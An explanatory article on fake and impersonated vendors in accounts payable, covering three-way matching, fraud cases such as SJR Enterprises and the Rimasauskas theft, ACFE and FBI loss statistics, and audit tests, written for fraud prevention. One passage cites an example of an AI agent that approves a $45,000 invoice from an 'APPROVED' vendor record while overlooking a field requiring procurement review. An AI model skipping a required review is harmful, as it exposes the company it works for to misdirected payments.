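# Fake vendors in accounts payable, and what vendor checks suggest for AI agents buying from new merchants

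## What is a vendor master file, and how does it lead to a payment?

A vendor master file is a company's record of the vendors it has approved to be paid for goods and services. It lists each vendor's name, tax number, address and bank account. Accounts payable, the function that checks and pays the company's bills, uses these details when it sends money. Several kinds of fraud involve adding a false vendor to the file or putting a false bank account in a real vendor's record. An employee may enter a fictitious vendor, one with no real business to supply what it bills for. Or someone outside the company may pose as a vendor the company has used for years. In both cases, the company sends the money through the same steps it uses for a legitimate bill.

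### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a factory needs 100 drums of solvent. Someone in production fills in a requisition, an internal request that does not yet commit the company to anything. Software can also create requisitions. *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection* (Tritscher, Gwinner and colleagues, 2022) describes how a planning run in SAP, a common business-management system, turns forecast demand into requisitions.

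A buyer in the purchasing department then converts the requisition into a purchase order, which names the vendor, the quantity and the price (say €40 a drum), and sends it to the vendor. Some public bodies split this step between officials. Under the county procedure in Oklahoma State University Extension's *Requisition*, a purchasing agent enters the account to be charged and signs, the county clerk numbers and certifies the order, and the agent then places it with the vendor and sends a copy to the receiving officer. The purchasing system may already use the vendor master file at this stage. The audit checklist in University of Toledo's *Purchasing* includes a question on whether the system verifies the vendor against an approved master file while staff create the order.

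When the drums arrive, a receiving clerk counts them and records a goods receipt. *Evidence of receipt of goods*, a rule in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires state bodies to keep delivery receipts, inspection reports or equally satisfactory evidence on file for audit. They must also cancel each one after use so that nobody can use it to support a second claim.

The vendor, meanwhile, sends an invoice, and a clerk in accounts payable enters it. The company now has an order, a receipt and an invoice, each from a different hand, and compares them. This comparison is the three-way match. *Blockchain Based Accounts Payable Platform for Goods Trade* (2021) gives the conditions as inequalities. A two-way match uses only the order and the invoice:

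- invoiced quantity ≤ ordered quantity
- invoiced price ≤ ordered price

The three-way match adds the count from the loading dock:

- invoiced quantity ≤ received quantity

Some companies run a four-way match, which also checks that the invoice doesn't bill for more than an inspector accepted. The company owes the accepted quantity times the ordered price. If 95 of the 100 drums arrive and the inspector rejects five of them, the factory owes 90 × €40 = €3,600, and an invoice for all 100 fails the match.

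Staff next attach the documents to a voucher for approval. The voucher is in effect a cover sheet that also carries the approvals and account numbers, as AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process* explains. The approver may be a manager or a piece of software. Another checklist from the University of Toledo includes a question about whether computer routines approve an invoice when it agrees exactly with the order and the receiving report. In New York, a voucher also goes from the agency through a budget check to the State Comptroller's office, where about 250 filters help select vouchers for audit, according to *Voucher, Vendor and Payment Processing* by Nichols, Sheriff and colleagues (2018). The auditors look for pricing criteria, proof of delivery and the invoice.

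The last step is the payment run, a batch job that collects approved bills as they fall due and pays each one to the bank account on the vendor's record. The job then records the payment and marks the invoice as paid in the books.

*BPI Challenge 2019* (2019), a log that a multinational paint company released for research, covers 251,734 order lines handled by 607 people and 20 automated users. *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay* (Porter, Masse and colleagues, 2019) analysed the log for a contest and counted about 236,000 lines under three-way matching. For most of those, the vendor could bill before delivery, but the system was supposed to block payment until someone recorded the goods. Only 1,027 lines used a two-way match, which requires no receipt, but the median two-way line was worth at least ten times the median three-way line. The company rescaled its amounts before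 release, so this ratio is more meaningful than the euro figures. Some bills, such as those from an electric utility, have no purchase order (AccountingCoach).

### What a vendor record holds, and who can change it

New York's vendor file had over 278,000 records in 2018. Each record has a supplier number, an address, and one or more "locations", which hold an email address for purchase orders and a bank account for payments. It also has a single primary contact, who is authorized to change the vendor's banking and address details. The record's classification determines whether agencies can issue purchase orders to that vendor.

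Different people create vendor records and update them. An agency employee can request a new vendor, but the Comptroller's vendor management unit enters it, according to a list of system roles from Buffalo State, a college in the state system. Vendors enter and update their own bank details, and Nichols and colleagues instruct agency staff to dispose of any banking forms they have. This keeps account numbers away from the people who process bills, but it also means that anyone who gains the primary contact's access may be able to redirect the vendor's money.

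Many organisations have no such arrangement. Joseph T. Wells, founder of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), described one case in the Journal of Accountancy in 2002. An accounting employee at a $100 million advertising agency created the record for a fake vendor herself.

The payment run uses the vendor record without checking it again, because a company that checks a vendor once, on entry, doesn't have to repeat the check for every bill. Porter and colleagues mention 1,961 vendors in the paint company's log, which works out at nearly 130 order lines per vendor. The matching conditions above compare only quantities and prices. The supplier number links the order, receipt and invoice to a vendor record, which supplies the bank account. No condition tests whether the vendor exists or whether the account belongs to it, so all three documents can match even when the vendor is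 fake.

Approving a vendor also doesn't determine which account gets the money. A New York vendor can have several locations with different bank accounts, and agencies have to work with the vendor to choose the correct location for each contract, order or voucher. Help-desk staff can still change the location on a voucher before it is approved. Checking that a vendor is approved is therefore separate from checking that an account belongs to that vendor, even where the same record is used for both.

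### Why services are easier to bill falsely

The match on the solvent order gives some protection because the buyer, the receiving clerk and the vendor each supply a figure. Companies deliberately keep these jobs separate, a practice called segregation of duties. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids any one employee to issue the order, match the receipt and the invoice, and authorise payment.

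A service such as consulting involves no goods to count at a loading dock. The person who ordered the service normally confirms that the vendor delivered it, according to Paylocity's *The Importance of Three-Way Matching in Accounts Payable*. The "received quantity" in the third condition then depends on that person's word. If the person is dishonest, or signs without looking, a bill for work that nobody did will match.

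False bills for goods can also be exposed when the goods turn out to be missing, whereas services such as legal advice or a marketing campaign leave no stock to check. Tritscher and colleagues had people run a simulated manufacturer in a real SAP system, with one participant acting as a fraudster. In one scheme, the fraudster raised the quantity on an order and then altered the expected quantity at the goods receipt. A rule in the system found that goods were missing and blocked the transaction. A variant got past the rules but left stock records showing items that were not in the warehouse, which a stocktake could have exposed.

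AGA, an association of government accountants, notes in *Billing Schemes* that most billing schemes charge for services, because it is easier to hide that a service was never performed than that goods never arrived. AGA gives no count to support this. Wells makes a similar point about "soft" billings, such as consulting and advertising, which are hard to check because the work is hard to quantify.

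The paint company's log shows how weak the record of a service can be, even when no fraud is suspected. Porter and colleagues tested whether each completed line followed the required order of events with matching amounts. 43.7% of service lines did, compared with 93.8% of the other lines in the same matching category. At least one amount differed from the order in 53% of service lines, compared with 1.1% of all completed lines. The median time between creating the order line, entering the sheet that records the service, and booking the receipt was zero. An automated user typically created the goods receipt from the approved sheet.

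None of this is evidence of theft. Porter and colleagues suspect confusion between unit prices and totals, or a fault in how the system converts service sheets into receipts, and they say tax, shipping or the rescaling of amounts may explain some mismatches. By value, 79.4% of service purchasing complied, so the failures must be mostly in smaller lines. Staff may also have entered some orders after the work was finished, which would explain the zero. But a receipt that appears at the same moment as the order is hardly separate evidence that anyone did the work, so a three-way match on such a line is close to a two-way match.

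A false bill is harder to trace after it is paid, because the books show it as an ordinary business expense. For this reason, the Arizona Auditor General's *Fraud Prevention Alert* describes billing schemes as especially difficult to detect.

### Where these frauds sit in the ACFE's classification

The ACFE, a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes a classification known as the Fraud Tree, most recently in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). The tree covers occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources. It has three main branches: corruption, financial statement fraud and asset misappropriation. Billing schemes belong to the last of these, among the "fraudulent disbursements", where the employer pays out money on a false basis. In a billing scheme the false basis is an invoice, whether for fictitious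 goods or services, at an inflated price, or for something the employee bought for personal use. The tree divides billing schemes into:

- Shell company schemes. The employee bills the employer through a company with little or no real activity. It often consists of "little more than a post office box and a bank account", in AGA's description, though it may be legally registered.
- Non-accomplice vendor schemes. The employee exploits a real vendor that knows nothing about the fraud. In the pay-and-return version, which Nonprofit Accounting Basics describes, the employee pays the vendor twice or too much, asks for the excess back and intercepts the refund.
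- Personal purchases. The employee buys things for private use and has the employer pay the bill.

The word "non-accomplice" excludes a real vendor that inflates its bills and shares the proceeds with an employee. The ACFE classifies that kickback under corruption in its fraud tree.

Some shell companies also supply real goods. Wells describes pass-through schemes, in which an employee's shell company buys goods and resells them to the employer at a mark-up, which is the theft. The three-way match succeeds because the goods arrive, the receiving clerk counts them correctly, and the price on the order already includes the mark-up.

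All of these schemes need an insider. In vendor impersonation, the fraudster is usually an outsider who emails accounts payable in a real vendor's name and supplies a new bank account for its payments. The Fraud Tree has no branch for this because it classifies only fraud that people commit against their own employers. The closest category is payment tampering, which includes an employee re-routing a vendor's electronic payment into a personal account. ACFE's *Fraud Examiners Manual* (2026) likewise lists billing schemes under fraudulent disbursements and gives payment fraud and cyberfraud their own chapters. The ACFE's statistics on occupational fraud therefore do not measure how often outsiders impersonate vendors. Accounts payable staff face both problems, and AGA's *Accounts Payable (Disbursements)* lists payments to someone posing as a legitimate vendor alongside the insider schemes.

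The split between insider and outsider fraud has exceptions. An outsider can set up a lookalike vendor, an entity or account that resembles a real vendor, and an insider can alter a real vendor's bank details. Typically, though, the two frauds change the file differently. An insider who invents a vendor adds a new record, then has to fabricate or get around the order and the receipt behind each bill. An impersonator only needs to change the bank account on an existing record, because the vendor is real, the drums arrived, the invoice is correct, and every matching condition holds. Someone watching for unfamiliar vendors might notice the invented one, but the impersonated vendor may have been in the file for a decade.

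Developers are now building AI agents for parts of this process. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), for example, describes separate agents for invoice validation and payment execution. In an example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent processing a $45,000 invoice accepts a vendor because its record reads "APPROVED" and low risk, but overlooks a field in the same record that calls for a procurement review. An approved record therefore proves little by itself, and it is not clear how much the lack of one should count when an agent first buys from a merchant (a seller it deals with on someone's behalf). It is also not clear whether the agent should stop and wait for a person before buying.

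## How do fake and lookalike vendors get paid?

To get money out of accounts payable, a fraudster needs a bill that someone at the company approves and a vendor record that leads to a bank account they control. They can invent the vendor or take over the identity of a real one. O'Reilly's *Checklist of Inherent Scheme Structure*, an appendix to a book on fraud auditing, calls these options "created" and "assumed". It also separates false billing, where nobody did the work, from pass-through billing, where somebody did.

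A company typically checks a vendor when adding it to the vendor file, and checks bills as they come in. Someone who invents a vendor has to get past both checks. Taking over a vendor already on file avoids the first check, but the fraudster then has to change the vendor's record without anyone objecting.

### An employee's invented vendor

The advertising agency fraud that Wells described in the Journal of Accountancy began when Stanley, a creative writer at the agency (Wells gives only first names), paid $35 at a county courthouse for an assumed-name certificate, which lets a person do business under another name without incorporating. He took it to a bank, deposited $100 in cash, and had an account for "SJR Enterprises" within half an hour. He gave the business address as the home of his girlfriend Phoebe, who worked in the agency's accounting department.

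Stanley used his home computer to print an invoice for $4,900. Phoebe had picked that amount because the agency rarely scrutinised invoices under $5,000. On her instructions, he billed for "services performed under contract 15-822", which resembled the wording on many other invoices. Phoebe then created a new vendor file for SJR, made false documents to support it, and put the invoice into a stack of much larger ones waiting for approval.

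Phoebe therefore added a complete new record to the master file, which she could do herself. The invoice still went to an approver, because bills under $5,000 needed approval too, but the approver was unlikely to look at it closely, particularly with bigger bills in the same pile.

Because they kept the invoices small, the pair had to send a lot of them. They took almost $700,000 over two years, which at $4,900 each would be about 143 invoices, or six a month. Wells writes that SJR's billings rose in amount as well as frequency, so the real number may have been lower. The pattern was easy to see, but nobody looked for it until Stanley's wife called the agency's internal auditor. She suspected an affair and wondered where his spending money came from.

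The auditor compared five years of costs line by line, found a small rise in consulting, and then went through the vendors. SJR had quadrupled its billings in a year and billed more than once a month, which consultants don't usually do. Some of its invoices had no folds, so perhaps nobody had mailed them. The phone book had no listing for SJR, and its address matched an employee's. The courthouse copy of the certificate led back to Stanley. He and Phoebe confessed, returned nearly all the money and got probation.

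In *How to Detect Shell Companies* (2021), fraud auditor Leonard Vona describes another case involving amounts just under a limit. A vice president at "Ambiva Corp." added R. Consulting Inc. to the vendor file and stole $130,000 in a month. The four invoices were numbered 1 to 4, and all were for "consulting services". Each was below the company's control threshold, although the first two had the same date and together exceeded it. Clark's *Prime crime* reports a much larger version at Amazon, where a manager who could approve both vendors and invoices helped create dozens of fake vendors.

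A fake vendor can also be paid on the basis of a false document other than an invoice, such as an employee complaint. CEP Magazine's *The top risk factor for shell companies* (2022) describes a company lawyer who handled allegations of employee misconduct. He wrote fake complaints in the names of real employees, secretly set up a law firm, and told the company he had settled the complaints, so the company sent the settlement money to his firm. According to the article, the person behind a shell company is almost always someone whose expertise the employer relies on, in fields such as scientific research, tax or building maintenance. Colleagues let that person choose the vendor and oversee its work because they don't feel able to judge either.

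When the false bill is for goods, the employee also has to make it look as if the goods arrived. In one case the U.S. Department of Justice prosecuted, a site manager named Jester invented a vendor called Global Solutions, Inc. and submitted 13 invoices totalling $87,356.31. She entered fake inventory into the system to hide that no goods had arrived. Her employer paid the invoices and billed its client for the same amounts plus a mark-up, so it made money on every false bill.

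The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Lee County Woman Sentenced To Ten Years In Federal Prison* (2025) describes a scheme by Madelyn Hernandez, who pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Between 2018 and 2024, she emailed invoices from purported fabric suppliers to the textile and apparel supply company she worked for, and directed the payments to accounts she controlled. The suppliers included one that was fictitious and one that was defunct. She also submitted false proof-of-delivery records and inventory reports, and received $4,199,498.42 in all.

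Her job helps explain why the false records held up. She had worked remotely for the company for 20 years, placing orders with vendors and managing shipping, according to The Independent. She both ordered the fabric and supplied the evidence that it had arrived, so an approver who checked her invoices against her delivery records was comparing documents she had forged.

The missing fabric eventually exposed Hernandez when the owner found discrepancies in the company's financial records, including its inventory. While the company was investigating, she sent it a message, purportedly from a relative, saying that she had died after complications from surgery. She later admitted to federal agents that she had sent it.

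### A shell company that resells real goods

A pass-through scheme also adds a new vendor to the file, but this vendor does deliver goods. Another of Wells's cases in the Journal of Accountancy involves a cement manufacturer in West Virginia. Lincoln, its chief purchasing agent, personally authorised adding a new limestone supplier, Majors and Co., to the list of approved vendors. Within a few months Majors was the manufacturer's only source of limestone. Majors was properly incorporated, and Lincoln and his wife, Linda Majors, had signed its corporate documents as officers.

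This scheme doesn't need a forged document, because the limestone was delivered. Lincoln only had to keep quiet about his connection to the vendor. The controls that could have stopped him were vendor approval and the choice of price, and he made both decisions.

The auditors got quotes from five nearby suppliers and found that Majors charged 60% more on average, so about 60 cents of every $1.60 the manufacturer paid was excess. Lincoln made $1.3 million in just over a year. If that was the whole excess, and Majors bought its limestone at the going price, the manufacturer paid Majors roughly $3.5 million.

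A stocktake exposed Hernandez, but in this case it only confirmed that the deliveries were real. A junior auditor had watched workers measure the contents of the cement silos and had double-checked every figure. His supervisor at first suspected that he had made a mistake, because spending on raw materials had soared while the inventory had barely changed. Once she accepted the count, the price was the obvious thing to check. Lincoln told her that limestone had gone up by nearly 50%. He said the rise was probably temporary but claimed not to know the cause, which made her wonder how he could predict that it would end.

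Prices for services are harder to compare. The Journal of Accountancy's *Do you really know where the money's going?* (2017) describes a kitchen manufacturer whose marketing manager persuaded the owner to invest about $125,000 in the business's online presence. The manager set up a search-marketing company with an impressive website and his wife as director, got the owner to approve its inflated quote, and hired inexpensive contractors to do the work. The owner knew little about online marketing and had no reason to doubt the price until he met a consultant at a networking dinner. The consultant was amazed by the price and had never heard of the vendor.

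An employee may also need an excuse for dropping the old supplier. In one of Vona's cases, a contract officer moved business from a publicly traded supplier to a private one, North Atlantic Supplies, on the grounds that it was a registered minority vendor. North Atlantic's invoice numbers rose in irregular steps, as if it were also billing other customers, but the whole range was too narrow for a real business. The employer's purchase orders had later dates than the invoices they were supposed to authorise, and over twelve months the employer went from paying in 30 days to paying in 15. Vona writes that none of these signs alone would have revealed the fraud, which cost the employer $500,000.

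### An outsider's copy of a real vendor

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian citizen, stole more than $120 million from two American companies by using the name of a vendor they already paid. The prosecutors' documents do not name the three businesses, but the Los Angeles Times' *Man involved in scheme that bilked Facebook and Google* (2019) identifies the victims as Google and Facebook, and the vendor as Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese hardware maker.

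The scheme started with a real company in Latvia. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million*, Rimasauskas incorporated it under the same name as the hardware maker. But the Latvian broadcaster LSM found in company records that another man had set up Quanta Computer Inc. SIA on August 5, 2013, with share capital of €1, and sold it to Rimasauskas ten days later. Its registered address was an apartment building in Daugavpils. The Latvian register told LSM that it only has to check for similar names within Latvia, so it didn't have to consider a company in Taiwan.

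The company let Rimasauskas open accounts in the vendor's name at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees and agents of Google and Facebook then received emails that appeared to come from Quanta's staff, directing them to send money owed to Quanta to these accounts. Google and Facebook regularly did multimillion-dollar transactions with Quanta, so very large payments were not unusual. Anyone who compared the name on the new account with the vendor's name would have found a match.

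Rimasauskas also used forged invoices, contracts and letters to explain to banks why so much money was moving through the accounts. These papers bore false corporate stamps and what appeared to be the signatures of the victims' executives. According to prosecutors, it was the emails that deceived Google and Facebook.

The indictment in the Facebook and Google case describes money that the companies owed the real vendor for legitimate goods and services. If that is right, the payments could have passed a three-way match. Some news reports give a different impression, such as The Quint's *Man Dupes Facebook and Google of Millions For Work He Didn't Do*, which describes payment for work that never took place.

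The Quint, citing the New York Times, reports that Google lost $23 million in 2013 and Facebook lost $98 million in 2015. If those dates are right, Rimasauskas got the $23 million within five months of buying the Latvian company. Latvia's State Police told LSM that US authorities had sent them a request in 2014, which would have been before the Facebook theft.

After each theft, he had the money quickly wired on to accounts in Latvia, Cyprus, Slovakia, Lithuania, Hungary and Hong Kong. Lithuanian authorities arrested him in March 2017 and extradited him to New York that August. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in March 2019 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Lithuanian Man Pleads Guilty To Wire Fraud*). That December, a judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Lithuanian Man Sentenced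 To 5 Years In Prison*). The victims and their banks had acted quickly enough to recover much of the money before his arrest became public.

Prosecutors did not describe what happened in the victims' vendor files. Staff may have added the Latvian company as a second Quanta, in which case the fraud had to pass the check on new vendors, under a name the reviewer would recognise as a large supplier. If staff instead put the new bank account on Quanta's existing record, the fraud had to pass whatever check the companies made on changes to bank details.

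Employees set up lookalike vendors too. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Insider Convicted of Defrauding Baton Rouge Company* (2018) describes a woman who had handled accounting matters for an engineering company and admitted creating a shell company, Cappo, LLC, whose name was similar to that of one of her employer's actual vendors. She had her employer pay Cappo by cheque and wire, and a court later ordered her to repay $387,025.75. A colleague who noticed Cappo on a payment list might well have taken it for the vendor they knew. Vona warns that software doesn't help much in finding such pairs, because searches for similar names tend to produce false positives.

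Paul Welch, the IT manager at the Washington State energy manufacturer Algas-SDI, imitated a company that his employer had never dealt with. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *California man pleads guilty to wire fraud for $1 million fraud scheme*, he created email addresses and payment-processor accounts under a name very similar to a real computer services company's in the state. He then charged Algas-SDI's credit cards for IT equipment and services. The money went straight to his processor accounts, so he didn't need to get a bank account into the vendor file.

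Between 2021 and January 2024, Welch made at least 250 of these charges, for about $879,175, or roughly $3,500 each. Algas-SDI tried several times to verify them. When staff asked for invoices, Welch emailed forgeries designed to look like the real company's. The resemblance helped because anyone who looked up the name on the invoice could find a genuine business that sold computer services. KIRO 7's *California man sentenced for embezzling nearly $1M from Kent employer* reports that a judge sentenced him to a year and a half in prison.

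Gwendolyn Brandon, a supervisor at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, admitted creating fake invoices that looked like those of legitimate vendors and directing her own staff to approve the payments. The staff did not know the invoices were false, according to CBS News' *Former CDC supervisor pleads guilty to stealing more than $190,000* (2026). There were at least 46 invoices, each for between $2,230 and $9,970.

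### A real vendor with a new bank account

An outsider doesn't need a company if they can persuade the victim to change the account on a real vendor's record. In June 2026, a business in Weld County, Colorado, received an email that appeared to come from an existing vendor and asked for future payments to go to a different account. Staff updated the record, and over the next four months the business paid $200,936.23 to the fraudster while dealing with the real vendor as usual, according to North Forty News' *Weld County Business Loses More Than $200,000 in Vendor Payment Scam* (2026).

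The email was the only forged document. It had to pass the check that staff make before changing a vendor's bank details, such as calling the vendor on a phone number they already have.

These emails often depend on a small change to an address. A fraudster posing as a building contractor to the City of Milwaukee copied the contractor's signature and logo but used an address that ended in ".us" instead of ".com". FOX6 News' *Milwaukee recovers nearly $461K after fraud scheme targets city vendor* reports that the city sent $460,866 to the wrong account and got it back because a bank had frozen the funds. Milwaukee now plans to ask vendors for their old account details when they request an account change.

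That safeguard might not have helped Surfside Beach, a town in South Carolina. Scott Calvert, who covered the case for the Wall Street Journal, discussed it in an interview for WFAE's *SC beach town loses $500,000 in phishing scam* (2026). The town owed Wildcat Contractors about $545,000, the fourth payment for burying power and fibre-optic lines. On the morning of March 9, the public works director exchanged messages with Wildcat's chief executive about the timing of the cheque. Ninety minutes later, someone posing as Wildcat's project manager asked for an electronic transfer instead. A few days later, the town sent the money to an account in Utah.

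The fraudster had registered a domain that replaced the "l" in "wildcat" with an "i". They typed the "i" as a capital, which looks identical to a lowercase "l" in many email fonts. They had also registered "surfsidesbeach.org", with an extra "s". The two domains let the fraudster pose as each side to the other, and people at both Wildcat and the town wrote to the impostor without realising it. It is still unclear how the fraudster timed the request so well. The town says a forensic analysis found no improper access to its email accounts, and Wildcat has said something similar.

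If the town had paid the earlier instalments by cheque, it may have had no bank account on file for Wildcat. The impostor would then have been supplying a first account rather than replacing an old one. A control that runs only when someone changes an existing account number could miss this, and the vendor would have no old account to quote.

An employee with access to online banking can divert a payment without changing the vendor master file. The Journal of Accountancy's 2017 article describes a small media company whose finance administrator sometimes entered her sister's bank details in place of a supplier's. She sent these payments for approval to the co-founder who didn't compare them with the invoices. A couple of weeks later, she submitted the same invoice again, with the correct account, to the co-founder who did. The supplier got its money, so it had no reason to complain. She took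 about $75,000 over three years, until she fell ill and an unpaid supplier phoned the office.

This scheme generally has a weakness, which is that the real vendor can notice it hasn't been paid. The real contractor in Milwaukee reported the missing money within weeks. In Surfside Beach, neither side realised what had happened for 45 days, and Wildcat still wants its $545,000.

### A dormant record brought back into use

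A fraudster can avoid complaints from an unpaid vendor by impersonating one that the company no longer buys from. Vona classes the takeover of either an active or a dormant vendor as "assumed identity", but he describes the first as temporary and says the second can be permanent. A likely reason is that a business with no outstanding bills isn't waiting for money. His presentation has no worked example of a dormant-vendor case, so the steps here are based on the traces he tells auditors to look for.

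Someone with access to the master file, or with influence over a colleague who has it, finds a vendor that the company hasn't paid for a long time. They change the key fields on its record, which Vona lists as the address, bank account, telephone number and government identification number. They then submit forged invoices in the old vendor's name, with false delivery records if the invoices are for goods. The check on new vendors doesn't apply, because the company approved this one years ago. The fraudster only has to get past any check on changes to vendor records and the usual approval of invoices.

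To find invented vendors, Vona looks for records with missing details, records created outside working hours, and addresses or bank accounts that match an employee's. To find revived vendors, he looks for changes to vendor records, which an auditor can spot by reading the edit log or comparing the current file with an earlier copy. Sorting the file by creation date would not bring a revived vendor to the top, since its record may be older than those of most vendors the company still uses.

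The defunct company in Hernandez's case may have been a revived vendor, but prosecutors did not say whether her employer had ever bought from it. If it had not, she used the company's name for a vendor that was new to her employer. Vona treats the theft of an outside company's identity as a separate category and considers searches of the master file poorly suited to finding it, because the stolen details belong to a real business.

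### What is new to the victim in each scheme

The table below shows which parts of the payee's identity are new to the victim's vendor records. SJR Enterprises was a new name, but an assumed-name certificate doesn't create a company, so the vendor was legally Stanley, who was already on the payroll. In the Rimasauskas case, the name was familiar but the legal entity was new, and someone would have had to check more than the name, such as the country of registration, to notice. When an impostor changes a real vendor's bank details, the record still refers to the real business, and only the account holder is different.

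The last two schemes involve no new vendor. All five normally use a new bank account, but so does an honest vendor that has changed banks.

| Scheme | Vendor name | Legal entity | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's invented vendor (SJR Enterprises) | New | New, if there is one; sometimes only an employee's trading name | New |
| Shell company that resells real goods (Majors and Co.) | New | New | New |
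| Outsider's lookalike of a real vendor (Rimasauskas) | Same as a known vendor's, or nearly so | New | New |
| Real vendor's bank details changed (Weld County) | Not new | Not new | New |
| Dormant vendor record revived | Not new | Not new | New |

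## What do these frauds cost, and how are they found?

Nobody knows how much companies lose to fake vendors, because nobody can count the false bills that go unnoticed. The available figures come from frauds that somebody found and reported. The main source on fraud by insiders is a survey of fraud examiners. Figures on fraud by outsiders come from complaints to the FBI and a survey of corporate treasury staff.

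### What fraud examiners report

The ACFE ran its latest survey online from July to September 2025. It asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024, as long as the investigation was over and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402.

Billing schemes appeared in 508 of these cases, or 21%. The median loss was $90,000 and the median scheme lasted 14 months. A quarter of the billing cases cost $20,000 or less, and a quarter cost $371,000 or more. The mean loss was higher than the median, at $694,000, because a few cases were very large.

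The ACFE also gives a "velocity" of $6,400 a month for billing schemes, which is the median loss divided by the median duration, so a typical scheme doesn't necessarily take that much every month. Across all types of fraud, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1,115,000 for those that ran for more than five years. Fraudsters may get greedier with time, as the pair behind SJR Enterprises did. The fraudster's rank probably explains some of the difference too. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost a median of $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees.

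Many of the cases that reach the courts or the newspapers are larger than the median billing scheme. Jester's $87,356 in false invoices is close to the median, but Cappo's $387,026 is just above the upper quartile, and SJR's takings of almost $700,000 are well above it. Hernandez's fraud ran for about six years, and only 5% of the frauds in the survey lasted longer than five.

The survey probably overstates the typical loss, since each examiner described their largest case. That matters most for the 29% of respondents who had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years. The survey also misses undiscovered frauds, which may be mostly small or just well hidden. The 21% is a share of reported cases, so it doesn't measure how many companies have a fake vendor on file.

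It also overstates the share of fictitious vendors, since it includes personal purchases and inflated invoices, and the ACFE's tables don't list shell companies separately. There may be a smaller error in the other direction, because the ACFE classifies conflicts of interest in purchasing as corruption, and examiners may have recorded some cases like Lincoln's limestone company there.

Billing schemes appeared in 28% of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 18% at larger ones. By industry, the share ranged from 13% in banking and financial services to 35% in construction and in agriculture.

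Across all the frauds in the survey, 56% of organisations recovered nothing and 15% recovered everything, so the advertising agency was unusually lucky to get back nearly all of its money from Stanley and Phoebe.

The ACFE's best-known figure is fraud examiners' estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year. The ACFE applies this estimate to gross world product to get a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion. Neither figure separates vendor fraud from other types of fraud.

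### What outsiders take

Statistics on vendor impersonation usually fall under business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses by email as someone the victim trusts, such as a vendor or an executive, and gets staff to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise with losses of $3,046,598,558, or about $123,000 per complaint. These made up 2.5% of all complaints but nearly 15% of reported losses, the largest share after investment fraud.

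The FBI's tables of crime types don't divide the $3.05 billion total for business email compromise by who the fraudster pretended to be, so some of it has nothing to do with vendors. The total also leaves out losses of victims who never complained to the center. The average of $123,000 per complaint can't be compared with the ACFE's $90,000, which is the median of cases that examiners picked for their size.

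The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 treasury practitioners in January 2026 about the previous year. It reports that business email compromise, including failed attempts, affected 74% of organisations, but it isn't clear which organisations this percentage covers. A chart with nearly the same figure covers only the 76% of organisations that had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud. If the 74% has the same base, the share of all respondents is about 56%.

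AFP says the fraudsters mainly impersonate vendors or executives, but doesn't say how often they do each. The nearest figures are from a question about the sources of fraud, where 33% of organisations that had experienced payments fraud reported manipulated payment instructions and 26% reported invoice fraud. Neither category is the same as vendor impersonation, since a fake executive can also send payment instructions. The categories also overlap. One respondent described a fraudster who took over a vendor's mailbox and sent invoices that passed every approval step. The fraudster also asked for payments to go to a new bank account, and staff entered it before the treasury department could confirm it. That case could count as email compromise, invoice fraud and manipulated instructions.

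Organisations often lose no money to an attempted fraud. Among those that experienced payments fraud of any kind, 48% of those with revenue below $1 billion lost money, as did 66% of larger ones. Recovery was better than in the ACFE's cases, with 30% of the organisations recovering more than three quarters of the lost funds and 20% recovering nothing. A likely reason is that a bank can sometimes freeze a misdirected transfer in time, as in Milwaukee, whereas an employee who has been stealing for a year has had time to spend the money.

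Only 3% of the organisations in AFP's survey named an internal party as a source of fraud. Treasury staff see forged cheques and suspicious transfers, but a fake vendor's invoice reaches them as an approved bill, so the survey may miss some fraud by insiders.

### Who notices first

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE's survey. Internal audit came next at 15%, followed by management review at 13%. These figures cover every type of occupational fraud, so the shares for billing schemes could differ.

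Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. A real vendor may complain about a diverted payment, but an invented one has no honest staff to do so, so the tip has to come from someone else who notices something odd, such as a colleague or, in the SJR case, the fraudster's wife.

Automated monitoring of transactions or data first detected about 3% of the frauds, although 49% of the victim organisations had some form of proactive data monitoring. The 3% understates how much data analysis contributes. The survey asked how each fraud first came to light, so the SJR case would presumably count as a tip, even though the auditor had to compare costs and vendors to find the fake vendor. Internal auditors also run their own data tests, and the ACFE may count what they find under internal audit.

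When automated monitoring did find a fraud, it found it after a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for tips. Organisations with proactive monitoring had a median loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for those without it. Monitoring may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that monitor their data differ in other ways. For example, 58% of organisations with 100 or more employees had monitoring, compared with 17% of smaller ones. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses, and a code of conduct was associated with a 50% reduction, nearly as large as the one for monitoring. A written code is unlikely to stop half of all theft, so at least part of these differences must come from the kind of organisation that has such controls.

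### Tests on the vendor file and its payments

Auditors look for fake vendors by comparing the vendor master file with other records and by searching payments for unusual patterns. Some tests need only the vendor file, while others need payroll records or a list of every invoice paid.

The best-known test looks for vendors that share details with employees. City of Tulsa Internal Auditing's *Vendor to Employee Data Comparison* (2016) describes how a consultant compared names, addresses, tax or social security numbers and bank accounts in vendor records with those of current and former employees. This test could have exposed SJR in its first month, because the vendor's address was Phoebe's home.

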